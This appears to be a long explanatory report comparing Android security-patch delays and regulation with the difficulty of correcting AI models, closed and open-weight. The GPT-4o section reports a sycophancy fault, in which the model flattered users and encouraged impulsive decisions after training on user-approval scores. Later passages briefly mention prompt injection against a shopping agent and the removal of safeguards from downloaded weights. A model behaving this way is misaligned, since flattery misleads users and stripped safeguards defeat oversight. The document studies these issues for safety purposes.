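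Acar and colleagues' results are mostly about Samsung, the source of 97% of their records. They report no delay for Google's Pixels, but they treated the date Google built the software as its release date, which makes Google's updates look faster. One of the researchers works at Google. Their finding that Pixels received regular monthly updates is easier to trust, since Google's published support lists agree with the records.

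### Why one manufacturer has several delays

Fragmentation makes Android updates a lot of work, but it does not explain why the same company updates some models faster than others. Samsung puts each model on a support schedule. Many expensive phones start with monthly updates, move to quarterly and then twice-yearly ones, and finally get none. Cheaper phones and tablets often start on a slower schedule.

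| Samsung's schedule | Average delay after the bulletin | Average number of updates received | Typical time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 25 days | 33 | 30 days |
| Quarterly | 42 days | 9 | 53 days |
| Twice-yearly | 62 days | 4 | 91 days |

Phones on a slower schedule would naturally get fewer updates, but each update also arrived later, measured from its own bulletin. The most likely reason is that Samsung works on the monthly phones first. In the American data, a model's age mainly affected how many updates it got and had almost no effect on the delay once an update was on its way, so the delay is probably not because older phones are harder to update.

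Delays also varied by country, even among Samsung phones on the same monthly support schedule, and Samsung does not explain why. Phones in Luxembourg, Russia, Switzerland, Uzbekistan and India got updates about 20 days after the bulletin. Those in Honduras, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Ecuador and Jamaica got them after about 50 days and received fewer than half as many.

Google avoids most of this by making few phone models. When Acar and colleagues wrote, Google supported 10 Pixel models, while Samsung supported 158 devices. Apple also benefits from making few models, and would probably deliver fixes somewhat more slowly if it sold as many as Samsung.

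### Working out the average exposure

To describe all phones with one number, we can multiply each group's share of phones by its delay and add up the results:

*average exposure* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃

Here *s* is a group's share of the phones that receive updates, and *d* is its delay in days. In their introduction, Acar and colleagues give delays of 24 days for monthly support, 41 for quarterly and 63 for twice-yearly, all within a day of their detailed results for Samsung. With invented shares of 50% of phones on monthly support, 30% on quarterly and 20% on twice-yearly, the average delay is 0.5 × 24 + 0.3 × 41 + 0.2 × 63 = 36.9 days.

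The slowest fifth of phones accounts for 12.6 days of the average delay, slightly more than the 12 days from the fastest half. Moving the slowest fifth to monthly support would lower the average by 7.8 days, compared with 3.5 days if every phone already on monthly support got its updates a week sooner.

Even so, 36.9 days is too low, because researchers time each update from the newest bulletin it contains. A quarterly update based on March's bulletin also includes the fixes from January and February, which have been public for one or two months longer. If bulletins come out every 30 days and updates every 53, the average fix waits an extra (53 − 30)/2 = 11.5 days. With 91 days between updates, the extra wait is 30.5 days. Adding these waits to the quarterly and twice-yearly delays raises the average exposure to about 46 days.

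Phones that never get the fix have no delay to put into the formula, so we need to count them separately. Leaving them out without saying so would make the average misleading, and any delay we assigned them would be arbitrary. If 25 phones in 100 get no updates, the average describes the other 75, and the 25 stay exposed until their owners replace them.

Acar and colleagues cite an estimate that more than one billion Android devices no longer received security updates in 2020. They also matched published flaws to phones by Android version and chip, and found that a phone accumulates an average of 76 known flaws in its first three months without updates and 382 in two years. About 27% of these flaws can be exploited over a network. Many will never be used in an attack, but attackers have plenty to choose from.

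A phone can go months without security fixes while its maker still lists it as supported. Four American versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3 had received none for almost ten months, although the model was on Samsung's list for monthly updates. By then, 142 known flaws affected them, including six critical ones.

### What the law requires

The European Union's ecodesign rules for phones and tablets, which took effect on 20 June 2025, mainly address phones that get no updates. A manufacturer must keep free updates available for at least five years after it stops putting a model on the market. It must also deliver security fixes within four months after their source code is published.

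Four months is a loose limit, about twice Samsung's average delay on its slowest schedule. The four months also begin only when the code is public, so any time Google holds a fix back beforehand does not count. A more serious gap is that the rules apply to manufacturers "if they provide" updates, which may leave a company free to provide none. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements apply from December 2027, should close most of that gap by obliging manufacturers to deal with security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years.

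Since April 2024, Britain has required manufacturers to state how long they will support a product, but it doesn't set a minimum. Competition has pushed some promises well beyond what the law requires. Google offered seven years of updates with the Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung matched it with the Galaxy S24 a few months later. The law will probably make more difference to cheap phones, which rarely come with such promises.

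### Updating phones without the phone maker

Google's first large attempt to shorten the route was Project Treble, which came with Android 8 in 2017. It separated the code written for a particular chip from the rest of Android, so a manufacturer could change one without reworking the other. In the American data, phones with Treble got security updates after an average of 19 days, compared with 26 for other phones. Phones with Treble were newer, and their makers may have put more effort into them, so Treble may not account for the whole seven-day difference.

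Project Mainline went further by removing the phone maker and the carrier from the process for some parts of Android. Starting with Android 10 in 2019, Google split these parts into modules that it can update through Google Play, as it does apps. Acar and colleagues counted 25 modules. If the imaginary Bluetooth flaw were in one of them, Google could send out the fix itself, and Samsung would not have to prepare any of its 20,000 variations.

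Mainline only helps when the flaw is in a module. The April 2026 bulletin listed two flaws, neither of which Google could fix through Google Play. Mainline also doesn't help phones without Google's services, which include most phones in China. A company that forks Android therefore loses a source of security fixes along with the Play Store.

Android phones got faster fixes partly because Google took back control of code that it had handed to phone makers. Phone makers also improved on their own. Xiaomi's delay fell from 163 days for the December 2018 patch level to an average of 25 days in 2023. Mainline came too late to have caused much of the improvement that Schlabs and Lell measured between 2018 and 2019, since Jones and colleagues found that 87% of the phones ready for Mainline in 2019 were Google's own.

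### Fewer fixes each month

In 2025 Google changed when it publishes fixes. Under its Risk-Based Update System, monthly bulletins list only high-risk flaws, such as those attackers are already using, and most other fixes come out in March, June, September and December. The July 2025 bulletin was the first in ten years to list no flaws, and September's listed 119. The pattern continued in 2026, with two flaws in April and 85 in December, according to CyberSec24's *Android December Update Fixes 85 Security Flaws* (2026).

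The "high-risk" label depends on actual attacks, so a flaw can be rated critical and still wait for a quarterly bulletin. The worst flaw in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2026) for March could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, without the owner doing anything.

Google's reason is that manufacturers will have fewer patches to merge and test each month, so they may deliver the urgent ones to more phones. Android Authority adds that many cheaper phones never got monthly updates. For a phone updated quarterly, the old system was arguably worse than publishing nothing, because January's fixes were public for two months before March's bulletin, and anyone could study them while the phone was unprotected. If Google holds those fixes until March, attackers have less time to exploit the flaws they reveal.

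The change is harder to defend for phones that did get monthly updates. In the example, Google finished the Bluetooth patch on 10 April and published it on 1 June. Manufacturers now get about three months' notice of a quarterly bulletin, so an ordinary fix finished on 10 April would probably miss the June bulletin and come out in September.

GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, objects that the longer notice gives attackers more time to obtain the fixes. The private bulletins go to tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies, and a single leak could give attackers the details. Android Authority calls this risk hypothetical, because an attacker would also have to turn the leaked details into a working attack before the patch came out. But the notice has since grown longer. Releasebot's *GrapheneOS Release Notes* (2026) shows that a preview of 30 November 2026 already contained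 patches meant for bulletins up to May 2027.

GrapheneOS would prefer to keep security flaws secret for three days rather than three months. That would suit a project with few phone models and fast engineers, but Samsung could not test its updates in three days. Publishing flaws that soon would leave most Android phones exposed to them for weeks, as they were before 2025.

The new system lets manufacturers ship a fix as soon as they receive it, as long as they keep its source code private until the bulletin. GrapheneOS began doing so on 25 September 2025, when it offered its users the patches intended for December. GrapheneOS said Samsung was shipping a small part of the same set on its flagship phones. If more manufacturers did this, the longer notice would get fixes to people sooner, but attackers could compare the old and new software to find what had changed.

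Keeping a flaw secret achieves very little when the fix is already public elsewhere. divested.dev's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026) follows a flaw in SQLite, a database program that Android includes. SQLite's developers fixed it on 27 June 2025, and GrapheneOS users could get the fix 90 days later. Google's public bulletin did not include it until 1 June 2026, 339 days after the fix, and attackers could have read SQLite's code throughout. The writer, who sends patches to GrapheneOS, says such delays are close to the norm, but one example isn't enough to show that.

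The SQLite case also shows that measuring delay from the bulletin can understate it. A phone that got the fix on 25 June 2026 would count as 24 days late, although the fix had existed for almost a year. Studies that use the same method could therefore report shorter delays under the new system even if phones were getting fixes later.

Google can now be the slowest company in the chain. GrapheneOS complains in *GrapheneOS has fixed the massive Android 17 QPR1 kernel performance regression* that Google often fixes a flaw within days but then takes two or three months to ship the fix. GrapheneOS has an interest in making this criticism because it offers an alternative to Google's version of Android, but its early releases show that a small team can deliver the same patches sooner.

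Google also makes phones that compete with those of the manufacturers waiting for its fixes. In September 2026 it published a list of Pixel fixes that included some missing from the general bulletin. *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* (Rudra, 2026) reports GrapheneOS's claim that some of these extra fixes were for Android code that all manufacturers use, and that the others would not get them until December. If that is right, Samsung's customers had to wait three months for fixes that Pixel owners already had, and Samsung could not have released them sooner because it did not have the code.

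## Can a safety fix reach a model that people have already downloaded?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot update the copies people have already downloaded, whereas even a phone maker that is slow to release updates can send them to phones it sold years ago. The developer can publish a better version of the model, but the old file keeps working, and whoever runs it decides whether to replace it.

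Suppose researchers discover that a model recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. How soon users stop seeing that dose depends on who runs the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model run by an inference provider | Copy on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the flaw? | The developer, from its own monitoring and users' complaints | The provider, if customers complain or somebody publishes a warning | The owner, by noticing it or reading about it |
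| Who can act? | The developer, for everyone | Each provider, for its own customers | The owner |
| Can users refuse the change? | Rarely in an app; programmers can sometimes keep a dated version until the developer retires it | Yes, by moving to a provider that still runs the old version | Yes, by doing nothing |

The developer of a closed model makes the correction on its own computers, and people who use its app get it without doing anything.

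An open-weight model may run on many companies' computers. Li and colleagues found that 23 of the 29 inference providers on AI Ping offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in late 2025. Each of the 23 would have had to decide to apply a safety fix, and a customer who preferred the old answers could have switched to a provider that hadn't yet applied it.

A clinic that runs the model offline is the least likely to hear about the problem. Possibly nobody outside the clinic knows it has a copy, so the model will keep recommending the dose until a staff member spots the mistake or reads about it.

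### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented correction of a closed model, OpenAI fixed a fault that it had introduced itself. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year. An update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

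OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

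OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, which was not the problem here.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version.
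- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some of them said that it felt slightly off.

The company had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' impressions. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the harm without altering the weights. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

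The faulty version was in use for about five days, whereas even Samsung phones on monthly support waited an average of 25 days for a fix. But because of the same central control, the fault had reached every ChatGPT user within two days. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected people to find the change subtle.

This was also a fairly easy case, because users could see the fault within a weekend and OpenAI had a good earlier version to go back to. A fault that showed up in one conversation in a million could last much longer, and every user would be exposed to it in the meantime. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let bad behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good, and to announce small updates too. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early, but none of these measures would let an ordinary user decline an update.

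### What updates cost people who need a stable model

An update that improves a model for most people can ruin a researcher's experiment. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the *versioning problem*. Researchers assume that a model's name will refer to the same model next month, but the developer of a closed model may change it and doesn't always announce the change.

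One example is a test that asks whether a number is prime. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on this test differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Anyone who published a March result could have failed to reproduce it three months later. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can now check the results for that model.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) identified 20,575 papers that used closed models from the major providers. By June 2026, 71.6% of them relied on at least one deprecated model, meaning one that its provider planned to retire or no longer recommended. For 34.3%, the provider had already shut down at least one of the models. The number of papers citing deprecated models had nearly tripled since late 2025.

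These percentages overstate the damage somewhat, because a paper that compared five models counts as affected even if only one is gone. Some results also don't depend on running the model again. If a closed model writes a proof that people can check, the proof stays valid after the model disappears. The loss matters most for papers about how a model behaves.

A developer could largely solve the problem by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping it available for years, and giving them some assurance that it hadn't changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all of this. These measures would also have a safety drawback, since customers could keep using an old version that was flawed.

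A developer can't repair a dangerous model that someone has already downloaded, because the weights don't change unless their owner changes them. For the same reason, a developer can't break the experiment of a researcher who has kept a copy of the weights and recorded the settings. Researchers need the copy because a download site may replace or remove its file, and they need the record because different hardware or software can alter the model's answers.

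### Why nobody can recall published weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a large government-commissioned review of the evidence on AI risks, found no way to withdraw every copy of a published model or to ensure that every copy receives safety updates. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion and add that download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which keeps many casual users from getting it. Determined users can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Products that companies have already built with the model also keep its flaws.

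*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company could reverse, with its release of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have reversed. gpt-oss-120b was getting more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Automatic downloads inflate that number, as they do for Qwen, but even a few thousand independent copies would be too many to recall.

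OpenAI also has no list of those copies. Researchers have developed ways to mark a model's weights, or to tell from the weights which earlier model it was built from. These methods help identify a copy that an investigator can already examine or query, but they don't reveal copies on private computers.

People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, so a corrected version that refuses dangerous requests may not keep refusing them.

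### Why a model is harder to patch than a phone

Programmers can usually fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, because they can see what each line does, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that a short round of further training often fails to remove a flaw and sometimes only hides it. Retraining the model from scratch is more reliable but far too expensive to do for each flaw.

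Closed developers have this difficulty too, but they can put a filter between the model and the user to block bad answers while they look for a better solution. An open-weight developer can publish the same filter, but people who run their own copies can leave it out.

The next obstacle is delivering the fix. Phones and computers check for updates automatically, but no established system does this for model weights. If a copy runs offline, its owner may never learn that a new version exists.

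The new version may also lack changes that users have made to the old one. Suppose a hospital has trained a Qwen model on its own discharge letters, and Alibaba then publishes corrected weights for the original. If the hospital swaps the files, it loses the effects of its training, so it has to train the new version on the letters and repeat its tests. It may well decide that the flaw isn't serious enough to justify the work.

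Some owners don't want the fix. A flaw in a phone usually endangers its owner, who has a good reason to install the update. Some flaws in models also harm the owner, as when hidden text on a web page tricks a shopping agent into buying the wrong product and costs the owner money. But if users can get a model to help with a weapon, the likely victims are other people. Someone who wants that help will keep the old version, and the danger remains even if everyone else updates. An average exposure like the one for phones would hide this danger, because it would look excellent if 99 out of 100 users updated.

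### Keeping dangerous knowledge out before release

Since a later fix may not reach downloaded copies, developers have their best chance to make an open-weight model safe before they publish it. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biology that could be relevant to weapons out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched each document for words on a list of specialised terms. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter used a small language model in the final phase to keep flagged documents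 that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

To measure the effect, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the models the choices, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

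The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The test was demanding by the standards of earlier research, but it took only about 17 hours on two chips, so it doesn't show what a well-funded group could do in a month.

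Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly weakened the safeguards added after training, but it did not bring back the knowledge that had been filtered out. This may matter more to ordinary users, because a company that adapts a model for its own business can weaken the added safeguards without meaning to, but is much less likely to undo the filtering.

Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still answer the questions when given a text containing the answer, which a search tool could supply. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied texts together. The models were also small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model might learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

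Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best on whole fields of science and does little about general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to use filtering on gpt-oss had little effect. Sycophancy is also a general tendency, so filtering would probably not have prevented the GPT-4o fault. Knowledge that has good uses is also hard to filter out, since people who defend computer networks need to know much of what attackers know.

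The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* nevertheless ranks careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques. The other is a pre-release audit in which outsiders get full access to the model and test what it could do after hostile changes. The institute helped to run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so its support for filtering is not independent evidence. The case for early audits doesn't depend on those experiments, because a danger found after release can't be removed from copies people have already downloaded.

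### One patch for many derivatives

A derivative can be less safe than the model it came from, even if its maker only wanted to make it better at programming. Repeating the original safety training for every derivative would cost too much. Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a cheaper repair in *Safety Direction Adapter*. Their method computes a small change to the weights from how the original model handles harmful and harmless requests, then adds the same change to any derivative of that model. For small models, the calculation takes one or two minutes on a single graphics card, and whoever runs the derivative can remove the change.

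The patch was tried on public derivatives of four original models, using more than 12,000 prompts from 15 tests. The table gives the average change in points out of 100. A minus sign means the patch made things worse.

| Original model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
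| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The small Llama derivatives had lost an average of 4.9 points on refusing harmful requests, so the patch more than made up for that loss. Across all four measures, it recovered about 55% of what they had lost. But three of the eight became worse overall, and on the largest models the patch blocked so many harmless requests that the average fell slightly.

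The exact numbers are not very reliable. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. In some groups, using only one judge would have shown a decline in safety instead of an improvement. The prompts used to compute the patch also came from the same 15 tests as those used to evaluate it, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar requests.

A patch like this would work on the hospital's model without undoing its training on discharge letters. It could also work on many derivatives at once, since most come from a few families, although each original model within a family needs its own patch. But somebody at the hospital still has to hear about the patch, check that it doesn't block useful answers, and install it.

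### What download sites and inference providers can do

A download site can slow the spread of a dangerous model by removing it. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the developer should also publish a safer replacement, so that people have a reason to abandon the old version. This should work well on users who want the best model available, but it will work less well on those who valued the old one because it had fewer restrictions.

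Finding the dangerous models is hard in itself. Hugging Face hosts too many models for anyone to test by hand, and Casper and colleagues report that model-hosting sites struggle to identify the ones that break their rules.

Inference providers have more influence over current use, because they run the model for every answer. They can switch customers to corrected weights, change the instructions or add a filter within hours, much as OpenAI did. This helps more with large models. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, so a few dozen providers could protect most of its users. A small Qwen model can run on a laptop, where providers cannot change it.

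A developer can also use a *staged release*, in which it first offers the model through its own service, watches for faults while it can still fix the model for everyone, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for twelve days before the expected release of the weights, presumably for commercial reasons. Twelve days would have been enough to catch a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's, which became clear within three days, but probably not to catch rare faults or those that appear only after somebody has modified the model.

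### How long do old versions stay in use?

Nobody has measured how long old weights stay in use on private machines, so we cannot calculate a patch delay for open-weight models the way researchers have for phones. Some evidence exists about servers visible from the internet and about which models researchers choose.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on your own computer. Ollama doesn't ask for a password, and some users leave it reachable from the internet. The team scanned for such servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found them at 152,137 addresses. For each of five security flaws in Ollama, they listed the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded.

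Hardly anyone updated an existing server. The overall share of servers without the fix for one flaw still fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. The most common software version over the whole year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on the machine.

The true upgrade rate is probably higher than 3%, because a server that moved to a new address and then upgraded would count as one departure and one arrival rather than an upgrade. People who leave a server open to strangers are also likely to be more careless about updates than other owners. But these were ordinary software fixes that would have protected the owners themselves. The same people would probably be no quicker to replace a model's weights for somebody else's benefit.

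The scans also recorded the names of the models on each server. Half of the names appeared on 18 days or fewer, but the standard version of Llama 3, a 2024 model, appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. These figures show how long a name was visible somewhere on the internet, and a single machine may have kept its model for a much shorter or longer time.

Researchers seem to change models faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after 4 years, and those released in 2023 after 18 months. With each later year of release, models kept at least half of their peak use for 23% less time.

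Part of that decline could come from the method, which ends in 2025 and leaves out models whose use is still rising. A 2023 model that takes four years to reach its peak, for example, would be left out. This probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because Trišović found the same pattern after requiring models to have reached a minimum age, and only a few models had no clear peak. The year of release also predicted a model's lifespan better than whether its weights were open. That is mildly encouraging for the strategy of replacing unsafe models with better ones, at least among scientists.

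Businesses may be slower to switch to new models. The older DeepSeek and Qwen models kept their traffic on AI Ping after newer ones came out. Li and colleagues suggest that a company has little reason to switch once it has tested a version and adjusted its instructions to suit it. They warn that three months of data isn't enough to measure how quickly customers leave.

### Repairs without the developer's permission

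Open weights also let people repair a model that its developer has neglected. Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese research institute, could patch derivatives of Llama and Qwen because anyone can download both. With a closed model, they could only have reported the problem and waited. People who have downloaded a model can also add their own restrictions, or correct an outdated fact in minutes.

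More people can also look for flaws in an open-weight model. Zingg and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models came from studying open-weight ones, and that closed developers have used the results. Bengio and colleagues agree that openness makes it more likely that somebody will find a flaw, but add that it doesn't guarantee this. Software that anyone can inspect has sometimes contained serious flaws for years, and a model's weights are much harder to inspect than code.

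The strongest argument for a downloaded copy is that nobody else can change it or take it away. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, people running their own copies could have ignored the April update. They would also have been safe from the kind of interruption that occurred when export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. But they would still have depended on a developer for better models unless they could train their own.

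Zingg and colleagues think that openness currently helps attackers more than defenders. A defender who finds a flaw needs an expensive repair and has to persuade people to install it, while an attacker needs only one old copy. The argument is convincing for flaws that let users harm other people, since users who intend harm are the least likely to accept a fix. It is weaker when a model gives a wrong dose or a shopping agent is insecure, because owners want those flaws fixed and may be able to fix them before the developer does.

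## Who decides what the technology may be used for?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can ignore the developer's rules as easily as its safety fixes. Phone owners have had less freedom. Apple can keep an app off nearly every iPhone by rejecting it from the App Store, and Google will soon have a weaker form of that power over apps installed from outside its own store.

A rule about use has little effect unless someone can detect breaches and respond to them. Several companies and governments can do this at different points between the developer and the user.

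| Who can act | What they can do | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or Google, as owner of an app store | Reject or remove an app | Use a website or, on Android, install the app from elsewhere |
| Google, as certifier of Android devices | Obstruct apps from unregistered developers, whatever their source | Go through a slower procedure, or use a phone without Google's services |
| Developer of a closed model | Block requests and suspend accounts | Open another account or use another model |
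| Developer of an open-weight model | Sue under the licence | Run the model privately |
| Model-sharing site | Delete the file | Find another copy |
| Inference provider | Filter answers and suspend customers | Change provider or run the model at home |
| Government | Ban, fine, prosecute or restrict exports | Use foreign suppliers or copies already downloaded |

### Removal from an app store

On 13 August 2020, Apple and Google removed the game Fortnite from their app stores because its maker, Epic Games, had added a payment method that avoided their commissions. Android owners could still download the game from Epic's website, but iPhone owners who didn't already have it could no longer install it.

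That dispute was about money, but an app store's owner can use the same power to remove apps that a government dislikes. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of American immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. Pam Bondi, the attorney general, said the app put agents in danger, while its developer called it protected speech. Google removed a similar app, Red Dot, and said the department had not contacted it. No court had found either app illegal. The government needed only to persuade Apple, because American iPhone owners have no other app store.

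European law has taken some of these decisions away from Apple. Since 2024, iPhone owners in the EU have been able to use app stores other than Apple's. In February 2025, one of these stores began to offer a pornography app that Apple's store would have refused. Apple objected publicly but could not block the app.

### Registration for every Android app

Android owners can *sideload* apps, meaning install them from websites or rival stores. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, announced that Google would require a verified developer to register an app before people could install it on a certified device, meaning one that has passed Google's compatibility tests. The rule applies even if neither the developer nor the user uses the Play Store.

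Developers have to give Google their legal name, address, email address, phone number and a government identity document. Those who distribute only outside the Play Store also pay $25. They must list their apps and prove that they hold each one's signing key, the secret code that shows an update comes from the same developer as the original. Google doesn't review what the apps do. Frey compares the process to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search.

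Frey's timetable applied the rule to every app in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. Since 30 September, however, the check has applied in those countries only to apps from seven stores. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) lists these as its own store and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will begin extending the check to all other countries in January 2027, again with those seven stores, and will add every remaining source over several months.

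People will still be able to install unregistered apps, either from a connected computer with a programmers' tool or through what Google calls the advanced flow. The advanced flow, described in *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), requires the owner to switch on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day, and then prove their identity with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. After that they can install unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely, with a warning each time.

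Students and hobbyists can register without an identity document or a fee if they share their apps with only a few devices. Google first set the limit at 20 and has since raised it to 50.

### The argument over registration

Google defends the plan as protection against fraud. Criminals call people, frighten them with a story about their bank account or a relative, and talk them through installing a malicious app. The restart cuts off the call, and the one-day wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone. These steps seem well designed against that particular crime. Brazil's banking federation and the governments of Indonesia and Thailand have praised the plan.

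The evidence for the identity check is weaker. Frey reports that Google found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than among apps on the Play Store. But Google also scans and reviews the apps in its store, so the difference doesn't show how much identification contributes. Google has required identification in the Play Store since 2023 and says it has helped, but Frey gives no figures from before and after the requirement. A criminal can also pay somebody else to register. The check would still make it harder for criminals to start again after each ban, which is the main benefit Google claims.

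Marc Prud'hommeaux, a board member of the open-source app store F-Droid, started a campaign called Keep Android Open in October 2025. More than sixty organisations from over twenty countries had signed its open letter by late April 2026, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Tor Project and Proton. They object that Google would decide who may publish software even through stores it doesn't own. A list of developers' identities could also attract governments that want to find the developer of a protest app. Some volunteers write privacy tools under pseudonyms and would rather stop than send Google their documents.

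F-Droid is also worried about app signing, because it signs many apps with its own key, while Google's system ties an app's name to a registered key. F-Droid has called the registration requirement a threat to its existence. Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores, so the two may find a way to work together.

Pogorelec reports that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs, and adds that the rest is a small number "unless the app is yours". Few people will therefore notice the change. But the figure is little help in judging the campaign's main fear, since an app for dissidents in one country might have only a few thousand users. An advanced user loses a day only once, while the developer of an unregistered app has to persuade every new user to go through the whole procedure.

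Google says it checks developers' identity, not the content of their apps, and nothing so far contradicts that. But because Google can revoke a registration, others can demand that it do so. If Red Dot's developer had needed a registration in 2025, the government could have asked Google to obstruct the app on nearly all American Android phones, including copies from outside the Play Store. Phones running GrapheneOS or another system without Google's services would not have been affected.

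### How closed developers enforce their rules

App reviewers examine each version of an app but mostly don't monitor how people use it. The developer of a closed model can check every request. When customers open an account, they accept a usage policy that prohibits activities such as writing malware or planning violence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company enforces its rules on cyberattacks. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. The company also analyses past use for patterns that a single conversation wouldn't reveal, and it requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

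A company that provides its model through accounts can suspend users who misuse it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them, but the attackers had got into a few of their targets before it stopped them, and they could still move to another model.

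Because misuse is rare, most blocked requests can be harmless even if the classifier is good. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 million requests arrive in a day and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that a trick that got slightly past the blocking boundary would reach only harmless material.

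This control gives customers less privacy and means some of their requests are refused. They also depend on one company's judgement, usually with no outside body to appeal to. If they disagree with a rule, they can try a competitor, whereas iPhone owners had to buy another phone to do that.

### What a licence can forbid

Meta's licence for Llama is among the more restrictive for a well-known open-weight model. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama version came out must ask Meta for permission to use it, and Meta may refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, so the clause keeps rivals from using Llama and does nothing for safety. The licence also requires users to follow a much broader use policy, which bans military use, weapons development, malware, child exploitation and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, among other things.

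DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which is a few short paragraphs long and doesn't prohibit any uses. Anyone may use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice, and the developer gives no warranty.

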